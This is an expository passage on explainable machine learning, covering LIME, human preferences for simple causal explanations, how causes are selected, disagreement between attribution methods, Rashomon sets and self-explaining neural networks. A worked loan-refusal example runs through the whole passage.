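Description length is a more general measure. One version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The related principle of minimum description length also accounts for errors, by adding the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it. "The model declines applications with missed payments and no others" is a short rule, but it is wrong about an application that contains only a debt, which the model also declines. A longer rule is better if it shortens the corrections by more than the length it adds. But the total depends on the code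 used to write the rule and corrections, and people may be unable to read a compact code.

### How LIME limits the size of an explanation

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a well-known method that builds simplicity into its search. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an output as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)].

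Here x is the input and f is the model's score for the output being explained. G is a family of models that people can read, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is one of them. The local error L measures how badly g approximates f on inputs close to x. The complexity penalty Ω measures the size of g, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. "Argmin" means that LIME returns the g with the smallest sum of L and Ω.

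To estimate the local error, LIME makes altered copies of the input by leaving out parts at random, such as words of a text or patches of an image. It runs the model on each copy and calculates

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

For each copy, z is the altered input in the form the model takes, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain. The squared term is the difference between the model's score and the imitation's. Copies far from the original count for less because each is weighted by πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If D² is the number of blanked entries on the loan form and σ is 1, a form with one blank has a weight of 0.37 and a form with five has 0.007.

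A smaller σ makes the explanation more local. *s-LIME* (2022) describes a paradox in which locality and fidelity conflict, even though a curve looks straighter up close and a more local explanation should therefore fit better. The loan form suggests one way this could happen, since the smallest possible change is to blank a whole entry. With σ at 0.25, even forms with a single blank have weights of about one ten-millionth. The fit then depends almost entirely on the original application, which cannot by itself show what any entry contributes.

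For texts and images, Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty

Ω(g) = ∞ · 1[‖w‖₀ > K],

where ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights and the bracketed term is 1 if that number exceeds K and 0 otherwise. Explanations with up to K features therefore cost nothing, and longer ones are impossible. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME first uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them to zero. It then fits the surviving K features again without the penalty. Someone still has to choose K. Ribeiro and colleagues kept it constant, at 10 patches in their image example, and left other values to later work.

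A short list of the words a model relies on can be enough to show that the model is bad. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

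Sometimes no short explanation is faithful. If the model is strongly non-linear even near the input x, a linear formula will approximate it poorly. The presence or absence of image patches also cannot explain why a model classes sepia-toned pictures as retro, because the tone belongs to the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the explanation's error on the altered copies of x and showing it to the user.

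Trees can capture interactions that a linear formula misses. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes a method for using one tree to explain several outputs together. A version that limited the tree's size performed about as well as LIME on LIME's own error measure, and better on a measure that covers several outputs at once. Without a limit, a tree can reproduce the model's score on every altered copy, but on the loan form it might need 32 leaves, one for each possible version of the form, which would make it a table of results rather than an explanation.

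### What the loan explanation loses as it shrinks

The loan model only adds up its features' contributions, so we can calculate exactly how much error each omission causes. Let f be the logit for decline minus the logit for approve, which is 3.5 for this applicant. The evidence for declining adds up to 4.2, and income offsets 0.7 of it. The last column of the table gives the average squared error, over all 32 forms weighted equally, of the best linear formula for f that uses only the listed features and a constant.

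| Features listed | Share of evidence for declining | Sum of listed contributions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 50% | 2.1 | 0.78 |
| Debt, missed payments | 86% | 3.6 | 0.21 |
| Debt, missed payments, short history | 100% | 4.2 | 0.12 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | 86% | 2.9 | 0.09 |
| All four | 100% | 3.5 | 0 |

The returns from adding features diminish quickly. With no features the error would be 1.88. Including debt reduces it by 1.10, and missed payments by another 0.56. An explanation with three features covers all the evidence for declining, but it overstates the gap because it omits income, which counted 0.7 points in favour of approval.

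Debt and missed payments together add up to 3.6, very close to the true gap, but only because the two omitted features almost cancel out. If the same applicant had left her income blank, the gap would be 4.2, but debt and missed payments would still add up to 3.6. Checking an explanation against one case can therefore make it look more faithful than it is.

If an explanation could include only three features, a method that minimises this error would keep income and drop the short history, because income has the larger effect, regardless of its direction. A bank that listed only reasons for refusing would keep the short history and drop income, and choosing between these features is a matter of selectivity.

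### How strongly people prefer one cause to two

The usual defence of short explanations is that people like them. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested this by asking students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

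This could have been sound reasoning, since having two rare diseases is normally less likely than having one. Lombrozo therefore told 144 other participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, so they could work out the probability of having both. In another experiment, 108 participants watched a series of aliens being tested instead of reading the totals. The table shows how many chose the single disease at the four ratios that both experiments used.

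| Probability of the single disease compared with the pair | Written totals | Individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as high | 94% | 96% |
| Nine tenths | 89% | 59% |
| Half | 67% | 56% |
| One tenth | 39% | 41% |

Most participants still preferred the single disease when the pair was twice as probable, and the majority switched to the pair only at some ratio between two and ten. Lombrozo estimated that people who read the totals behaved as if the single disease began with odds of about four to one in its favor, so the two explanations would be equally attractive when the pair was about four times as probable. Only 18 people saw each ratio in that experiment, and the plausible range for the estimate is 2.3 to 6.

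Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memory. Some participants had watched individual cases in which the single disease was half as probable as the pair. Among them, those who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was under 7%.

The preference weakened sharply when participants didn't have to do any arithmetic. In a final experiment, Lombrozo told participants that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases and 50 had the single one. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the same ratio themselves. People may therefore use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't know.

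Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, propose that people also overlook absent causes. Suppose three independent causes are each present 80% of the time, and that either A alone or B and C together would produce the effect. A has a probability of 80%, and B and C together have 64%, so A looks better. But once the absent causes are included, "A and neither B nor C" has a probability of 3.2% and "B and C but not A" has 12.8%, so the two-cause explanation is four times as likely. In three studies with 982 participants, people tended to ignore the absences even when the explanations stated them. This tendency was weaker when an absence was necessary for the effect, or when the researchers described it as a cause of something else.

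### When people prefer more causes

Other experiments have found a weaker preference for simplicity, or the opposite. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects, as in the alien example. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed in a third causal arrangement. *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, from Neuroscience News, reports experiments in which 2,820 participants judged simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. They preferred the simple ones when they had no statistics about how reliable or common the causes were. When they had statistics, this preference often shrank and reversed.

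*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* offers a reason for the variation. A simple explanation is usually more probable before one looks at the evidence, but a complex one often fits the evidence better. The paper proposes that people use simplicity as a rough guide to prior probability and complexity as a rough guide to fit. Consistent with this, people favoured simplicity more when causes always produced their effects than when chance was involved, and more for physical systems than for social ones.

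Across five experiments, Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that people had a weaker preference for explanations with fewer causes when the explanations described mechanisms, meaning how each cause brings about its effect. An explanation with more causes can describe more mechanisms, which can give people a greater sense of understanding. The loan applicant might accept a longer letter if it described how the bank's model uses each entry, though she could feel that she understood the decision better without actually doing so.

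It is also doubtful how far the alien experiments apply to a classifier. The participants had to choose between rival accounts of what had happened without knowing which was true, whereas the bank knows that all four features contributed. If it mentions only two, it is reporting part of an answer it already has, not choosing a simpler hypothesis. People's preference for one cause over two means they would probably welcome the shorter letter, but it is no evidence that the omitted features didn't matter.

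### Experiments on size and visible workings

Experiments in which people use explanations, rather than rate them, measure something closer to understanding. Lage and colleagues wrote sets of rules that supposedly described how a system recommended meals or medicines to aliens. They chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right. The team recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria.

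They varied the rules in three ways:

- They changed the length, using 2, 5 or 10 lines with either 2 or 5 terms in each output.
- They introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, each combining several conditions. Some sets gave the concept a name on a separate line, while others spelled out its conditions wherever they applied.
- They repeated each condition between 2 and 5 times.

New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about six seconds to a correct answer, compared with about one second for an extra line. Over the ranges tested, new concepts added around 20 seconds in total and length around 10. Repetition had no significant effect on time. Participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and line than when the rules spelled it out in place. Inventing terms to shorten an explanation may therefore slow readers down, although the researchers suspect that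 better highlighting might remove the delay.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Participants answered questions about a changed fact less accurately than questions that asked for a prediction. An applicant who asks what would happen if she paid off her debt is asking the harder kind of question.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simple, visible model helps people make better decisions. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and the other half saw only the features and the prediction. For the ordinary apartments, the predictions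 were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights shown were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Participants would have done better on average by copying the model on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

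The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. The researchers expected that seeing the model's weights would affect whether people corrected this, but did not predict in which direction. The table shows the results across four experiments with 3,800 recruits.

| Participants | Design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
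|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | Less correction |
| 999 | Own estimate first, before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Some people warned about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People studying the weights probably failed to notice the strange apartment because of information overload. The warning drew their attention back to it, and making their own estimate first may have done the same. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features with their weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. That comparison was not planned in advance, but it suggests that the amount of information was part of the problem.

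These results concern one linear model, one task and lay participants, so an engineer looking for a fault might still benefit from seeing the weights. The researchers used the weights to design the apartment that the model got wrong. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first and showing a model's workings only on request. If a clerk at the bank had left a digit out of the applicant's income, a warning might be more useful than a shorter explanation, because a letter that named only debt and missed payments would give the loan officer no reason to check the income.

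### Sparsity inside a neural network

Researchers who study the internals of language models make a similar trade between size and accuracy. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state h as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The hope is that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, which the raw entries of h usually don't. A standard version minimises

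‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ,

where ĥ is the reconstructed hidden state and aᵢ, which cannot be negative, is the strength of direction i. The first term is the reconstruction error and corresponds to LIME's local error. The second is the sparsity penalty and corresponds to Ω. Raising λ leaves fewer directions active and usually makes the reconstruction worse.

The penalty also distorts the strengths of the directions that remain. Suppose the directions are at right angles and have length 1, and one has a true strength of s. The autoencoder's estimate, a, then minimises (s − a)² + λa, so a = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.4, a strength of 1.5 becomes 1.3, and strengths of 0.2 or less become zero. LIME avoids this by fitting its chosen features again without the penalty. Some sparse autoencoders avoid it by keeping a fixed number of the strongest directions, much as LIME keeps K features.

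In the loan example, decline beats referral by only 0.8 points, so a reconstruction error that is small compared with a logit of 3.8 could still change the output. Researchers therefore also run the language model with ĥ in place of h and measure how much worse its predictions get.

The number of active directions is also an incomplete measure of simplicity, because each direction is a new concept that somebody has to interpret and label. If the results of Lage and colleagues carry over, an explanation with ten unfamiliar concepts would be much harder to use than one with ten familiar features. A full description length would include the list of directions too, which can have many thousands of entries.

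Philosophers treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, qualities that make one explanation better than another. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) collects these virtues and applies them to explanations of AI outputs. It defines an explanation as simpler than its rivals if it explains the same facts with fewer theoretical requirements. By that definition, the sparser of two autoencoders would be simpler only if both reconstructed the hidden state equally well. Debt alone would not be a simpler explanation of the loan refusal than all four features, because it explains less. The bank could leave out only address, which contributes nothing to the comparison with approval.

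Zukerman also lists conservativeness, which is how much less surprising an explanation makes an outcome. For an AI output, this can mean explaining why a feature that seemed compelling did not decide the result. An applicant with a good salary may be surprised by the refusal until she learns that her income counted in her favour but was outweighed by her debt and missed payments. That explanation needs three features, including her income, which a bank would leave out if it listed only its reasons for refusing.

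## Selectivity: which causes to mention

A length limit restricts how many causes the bank's letter can name, but the bank must still choose which ones, because even a simple event has more causes than anyone would list. Miller reports that the psychologist Denis Hilton mapped the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. The map contained over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. Explanations that pick different causes of the same event can all be right. The philosopher Norwood Hanson observed that a physician might explain a road death by haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a faulty brake and a town planner by tall shrubs at the turning.

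John Stuart Mill thought that choosing one cause over the others was essentially arbitrary. Germund Hesslow disagreed, because different people tend to choose the same ones. He argued that people are actually choosing a question, which then determines which causes matter. The foil therefore rules out many causes but can still leave several. When the loan applicant asks why the loan wasn't approved, for example, the bank still has three causes to choose from.

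### Rules that people follow

People prefer abnormal causes to normal ones. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, although both were necessary for the explosion. Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed this rule in 1986, building on the work of the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. They reasoned that oxygen is present at every launch, whereas most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

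Kahneman and Tversky had already found something similar with the car accident that Hilton later mapped. In one version of their story, the victim took an unusual route home, and in another he left early. Participants who completed a sentence beginning "if only" tended to undo whichever detail was unusual. But when they imagined themselves as relatives of the drugged teenager whose truck hit the victim, they more often undid something the teenager had done. The causes people select therefore depend partly on whose perspective they take.

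People also favour causes that somebody could have changed. Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. Heavy traffic and other chance events had delayed him, but so had his decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose to imagine him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence. These experiments show which events people imagine otherwise, not which ones they would mention to someone else, but Miller finds that the criteria for both seem similar.

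Philosophers proposed necessity and sufficiency as rules for choosing which causes to mention. Lipton argued that people prefer a necessary cause, one without which the outcome would not have happened. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. The temperature explains the wings better than either mutation does, because the other mutation could have had the same effect. James Woodward argued that people also like a sufficient cause, which produces the effect by itself. He and Lombrozo added robustness, which means the effect would still have followed if other conditions had been somewhat different.

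Chockler and Halpern measure how necessary a cause was for an outcome by its responsibility, which they define as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In an experiment in which teams won or lost by counting triangles, this formula was better than two rival models at predicting how players divided responsibility.

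The last two rules come from treating explanation as conversation. Hilton drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say what is true, relevant and clear, and no more than the listener needs. An explainer should therefore skip causes the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to a listener who they believed already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to choose an abnormal cause that they thought the listener did not know.

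Irrelevant facts can do harm even when they are true. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the description also contained irrelevant details, predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when people learned that the experimenters had picked the details at random. Apparently, people had assumed that anything a speaker mentions must matter. In the same way, a letter that listed the loan applicant's address could distract her from the causes that mattered.

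One study in Miller's survey is evidence against selecting too few causes. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). People understood the system best when the explanations were both sound and complete, though these took more effort to follow. Sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. A true explanation that names only one or two causes is also sound but incomplete. But these participants were trying to understand a system in general, and someone with a single refusal letter may want a less complete explanation.

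### What the rules select in the loan example

The table applies the rules to the refused application. It also includes the simplest rule, which is to name whatever contributed most to the score for decline.

| Rule | Cause selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution | Debt | It adds 1.5 of the 3.8 points |
| Necessity | Missed payments | Removing them alone ends the refusal |
| Sufficiency | Missed payments | They fix the refusal whatever else is on the form |
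| Abnormality | Missed payments | Few applicants have them (an assumption) |
| Changeability | Debt | She can pay it off, but cannot undo a missed payment |
| Listener's knowledge | Short credit history | She may not realise that the bank counts it |

"Your debt counted against you more than anything else" and "the model declined you because of your missed payments" are both true, but they emphasize different causes. Debt makes up a large part of the score but predicts the output poorly. Of the 16 possible forms that include a debt, the model declines 10 and returns a tie on two, whereas it declines all 16 that include missed payments. Missed payments are therefore also the more robust cause.

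Judging causes by necessity gives a different result when the foil is approval. Missed payments have a responsibility of 1 for the refusal, because removing them alone would prevent it. But if the outcome to explain is that the model did not approve the application, then debt, missed payments and short history each have a responsibility of 1/3, because approval depends on any one of them only after the other two are removed.

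Changeability is the easiest rule to misuse, because paying off the debt would not by itself end the refusal. Debt is still worth mentioning if the applicant can wait. If the bank eventually stops counting her old missed payments and her credit history is no longer short, the model would refer her if she still had the debt and approve her if she had cleared it. A useful letter would tell her that the other two obstacles may go away with time but that she has to clear the debt herself.

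Iser proposes to automate these choices by writing the rules as objectives for a logic solver. Necessity and sufficiency depend only on the model, so the solver can check them directly. Abnormality requires data about other cases, and Iser defines it as a preference for conditions that explain the fewest of them. Iser also lists generality, a preference for conditions that explain the most. These two objectives conflict, so somebody still has to decide which matters more. The proposal is a research programme from a position paper, not a tested method.

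### Learning what the reader considers relevant

No solver can work out from the model what a particular reader knows or cares about. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates this by asking people about a few examples and predicting their answers for new ones. Its framework can select for relevance, abnormality or changeability, but its experiments tested only relevance. To select for changeability, a loan applicant could mark the features that are easiest for her to change.

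Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI. The researchers deliberately trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85.2% of the reviews in a test set. LIME, the method that imitates a model near one input, found the ten words that most influenced each prediction. The screen highlighted these in blue if they pointed to a positive review and in red if they pointed to a negative one. Selection then took four steps:

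1. Each participant looked at ten sample reviews, whose influential words also occurred in many other reviews. In the open-ended version, participants wrote down the words they thought important. In the critique version, they agreed or disagreed with each word that the AI's explanation highlighted.
2. A program labelled the words that a participant had endorsed as relevant, and an equal number of randomly drawn other words as irrelevant. It did not rely on explicit disagreements, because people often rejected a word merely for pointing the opposite way from the review as a whole.
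3. The program used these labels, about 100 per person, to train a simple classifier. From a list of numbers representing a word's meaning, the classifier predicted whether this person would find the word relevant.
4. For each new review, LIME again produced its ten words, and the screen greyed out those that the classifier predicted the person would find irrelevant. The grey words stayed legible, so a reader could still see that they had influenced the AI.

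In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Neither version of selection significantly changed people's accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions. Participants who had given input found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the work more mentally demanding.

In the open-ended version, people wrote down an average of 11.1 different words, and the ten most popular were all positive or neutral. In the critique version, people endorsed an average of 51.9 words, including negative ones such as "annoying" and "waste". The open-ended classifiers had so little input to learn from that they often greyed out useful words such as "best".

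For the second study, Lai and colleagues recruited 161 new people and did not ask them for input. They used the majority vote of the earlier critique group to train one classifier for everyone. The table shows the results for reviews the researchers drew at random for each participant, and the AI was again wrong about half of them.

| | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
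| Participants' accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |

Both differences are statistically significant. But when other participants judged the same 20 reviews as in the first study, selection again brought no significant improvement, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the reviews themselves, because people's mistakes had clustered on two of them. That is plausible, but the evidence that selection improves decisions still comes from only one comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

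The improvement would also be smaller in ordinary use. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people judged about 94% of reviews correctly with the original explanations and 95% with selective ones, so nearly all the benefit came from cases where the AI was wrong. If the AI had made mistakes at its usual rate of about 15% and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 88% and 91%, a gain of three points instead of seven.

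Selection probably helped by removing words that had misled the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. This gave people better evidence about the review, but may not have improved their understanding of the AI. They consistently reported understanding it better, but the researchers did not test this.

An engineer looking for a fault would want to see the words that this filter plays down. The classifier that recognised posts about atheism by the word "Posting" is an example, since most people would call that word irrelevant. In such cases, Lai and colleagues recommend selecting for abnormality, or keeping the original explanation intact and adding highlights to it.

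### How selection can steer the listener

Choosing causes based on people's expectations will tend to confirm those expectations, and someone with an interest in the decision can do this deliberately. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that an explainer may want to build trust while the listener wants to discover a surprising cause. A malicious explainer could give a reasonable-sounding basis for an unjustifiable decision so that the listener does not contest it. In one of their examples, the explainer attributes a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one.

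A selective explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose again that the model counted certain addresses heavily against applicants. A letter that mentioned only debt and missed payments could be accurate about both and still hide the applicant's best ground for complaint. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but when several reasons are true, the lender may still have some choice about which to emphasise.

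Software may be especially good at steering people because it looks impartial. In an experiment that Miller describes, Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a road accident that contained false assumptions. They later recalled these assumptions as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. An applicant may well treat an automatic explanation like the bystander's account, even though the bank decided what to include.

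Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to be part of a dialogue in which people can question the reasons for a decision and dispute whether it was justified. If an explanation relies on a simplified model, they also want people to learn where that model is reliable and why the explainer chose it. They support these remedies with theories of argument and justification, not with experiments. A dialogue would let the applicant ask about her address, but only if she already suspected that it mattered.

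### When explanation methods disagree

The choice of method can also determine which causes an explanation includes. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another.

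The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both lists. In the loan example, the top two features for the decline score are debt and missed payments, and the top two for the difference between decline and referral are missed payments and income. With *k* = 2, feature agreement is 0.5 and rank agreement is 0, because missed payments come second in the first list and first in the second.

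Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data describing criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features. For news articles, most pairs matched on both word and rank for fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

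Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that every attribution compares the input with something. Comparing an image with a plain grey one makes its grey areas look unimportant, while comparing it with a blurred copy makes it look as if the model ignores colour. Both results can be accurate for their own comparison. But some methods are probably also wrong. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler logistic regression models, and suggest that different methods make different errors when explaining complex models.

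People who use feature-attribution methods have no good way to choose between them. In one study, practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A bank could therefore try several methods, report the explanation whose top features it liked best and defend its choice by citing the method's popularity.

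*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much they disagree. This could spare people contradictory explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong. The training also produces a different model, so it cannot show which explanation of an existing model to trust.

### Sets of competing explanations

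Explanations can also differ because several models fit the data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest observed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that attributions can vary considerably between models in the same set, and that they varied most when training had started from different random weights. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls it explanation multiplicity when several explanations of one sample look equally plausible.

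*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 simulated credit scores. A simple formula computed each score from the length of a person's credit history, recent credit inquiries, late payments and the share of available credit in use. Li trained five kinds of model on the scores, all with low error, and measured how much each feature contributed on average. In the true formula, the share of credit in use contributed an average of 25 points and late payments 24. Two of the five models reversed that order.

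Li concludes that the data alone cannot show which explanation is right. The explanations in the example differ less than that suggests. Inquiries came first and length of history second in all five models, so a letter naming the top two features would have been the same whichever model the lender used. Li expects explanations to differ more when the relationships are more complex. That seems likely, since the formula in this example only adds up its features.

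Li addresses this by building a set of explanations that work about equally well and combining them. One language-model agent writes explanations in ordinary language, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions so that the explanations and predictions agree. Li tested the system on customer departures, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform, and reports that it beat existing methods on prediction accuracy and explanation quality.

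But Li counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the relationships in the data, whether or not it matches a particular model. The system could therefore help a bank learn what predicts unpaid loans, but not why its existing model refused this applicant. An explanation of the refusal has to match the model that made it, and the bank still has to choose which of the true causes to mention. The bank could borrow the idea of a set and give two causes, with the reason for selecting each: debt added the most to the score for decline, but missed payments determined the result.

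## Explicitness: what an explanation states and what it leaves to be inferred

A letter that names debt and missed payments as the reasons still leaves the applicant a lot to infer. She may not know whether one late phone bill counts as a missed payment, whether the bank declines most people or hardly anyone, or whether the same reasons would apply to her next year.

### Three meanings of the word

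Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call an explanation explicit if it is immediate and understandable, which depends largely on the units it is expressed in. Doctors who look for tumours in medical images examine features such as irregular or elongated shapes, so a score for irregularity means more to them than separate scores for thousands of pixels.

"Explicit" can also describe how much an explanation states rather than leaves to be inferred. The bank could name the foil, which people usually leave unsaid. It could give the base rate, which is how often the model produces each output across all applicants. It could also state the explanation's scope, such as whether missed payments lead to a refusal for everyone or only for people with similar forms. An explanation can be explicit in one sense but not the other. "You missed payments" is easy to understand but includes none of this information,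 and a page of footnotes could include all of it and still confuse most applicants.

Researchers who study learned representations use "explicitness" for a property of a network's internal numbers. A network that processes a photograph turns it into a list of numbers, often called a code. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call a code explicit if a simple mapping, such as a linear formula, recovers the value of a factor like the object's colour. A code that is not explicit may still contain the colour, but in such a tangled form that only another large network could extract it. A program can test for explicitness without asking people whether the code makes sense.

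### Building a self-explaining neural network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a model as readable as linear regression but nearly as powerful as a deep network. They began with the linear model and relaxed it in steps.

Their first change was to let the weights depend on the input. Leaving out the constant, the model becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ,

where a neural network computes the weights θ(x). Debt can now count more heavily against one applicant than another. But the formula only looks linear, because the network can choose any weights that produce the right total. Suppose a model has one feature and its score is 6x − x², which it presents as a weight of 6 − x multiplied by x. At x = 4 the weight is 2, so it seems that one more unit would raise the score by 2. In fact, the score falls from 8 to 5.

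To prevent this, the weights must stay nearly constant around each input, so that the model behaves there like the linear model it resembles.

The next change was to replace the raw features with a few concepts:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present, and k is small. Experts can define the concepts, or a second network can learn them during training. The explanation of an output is the list of k concepts, with the value and weight of each. The general definition also allows other ways of combining the k products, as long as each has a separate effect and raising one never lowers the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added the products in their experiments.

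They keep the weights steady by adding a penalty during training:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖.

The first term is how fast the score really changes as each input changes. J is how fast each concept changes with each input, so the second term is how fast the score would change if the weights stayed fixed. In the one-feature example, the concept is the feature itself and J is 1. The true rate of change at x = 4 is −2 and the weight is 2, so the penalty is 4. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with classification errors. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, making the weights steadier reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested.

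### Showing what a concept means

A network that learns its own concepts doesn't name them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose three requirements for learned concepts:

- Fidelity: the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input.
- Diversity: a few concepts that do not overlap are enough to represent each input.
- Grounding: people can immediately interpret each concept.

For fidelity, they train the concept network as an autoencoder, which must reconstruct the input from the concepts. For diversity, they encourage the network to use few concepts at once. For grounding, they show each concept's prototypes, the training examples in which it is strongest. In their digit model, the prototypes for one concept were mostly 7s and seemed to share a diagonal stroke. This concept counted strongly in favour of the predicted digit in both cases they illustrate.

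Prototypes leave the viewer to infer what the examples have in common, which an explicit explanation should make unnecessary. Two people might look at the same 7s and see a diagonal stroke, a sharp corner or simply the digit 7. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged explicitness only by inspection and did not ask viewers what they saw.

To test faithfulness, they set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted output fell. They then checked whether the largest drops matched the highest relevance scores. This is cleaner than removing pixels from an image, because a missing pixel needs some replacement colour. To test stability, they searched near each input x for the input x′ that gives the largest value of

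‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

A low result means the weights change little when the concepts change. The self-explaining networks did much better on this measure than LIME and the other methods tested. Those methods could be very unstable. In one test, faint noise changed the predicted probability of a digit by no more than 0.0001 but considerably changed the post-hoc explanations.

The paper's examples from a harder set of colour photographs show how concepts can help with debugging. The learned concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The model mistook one deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

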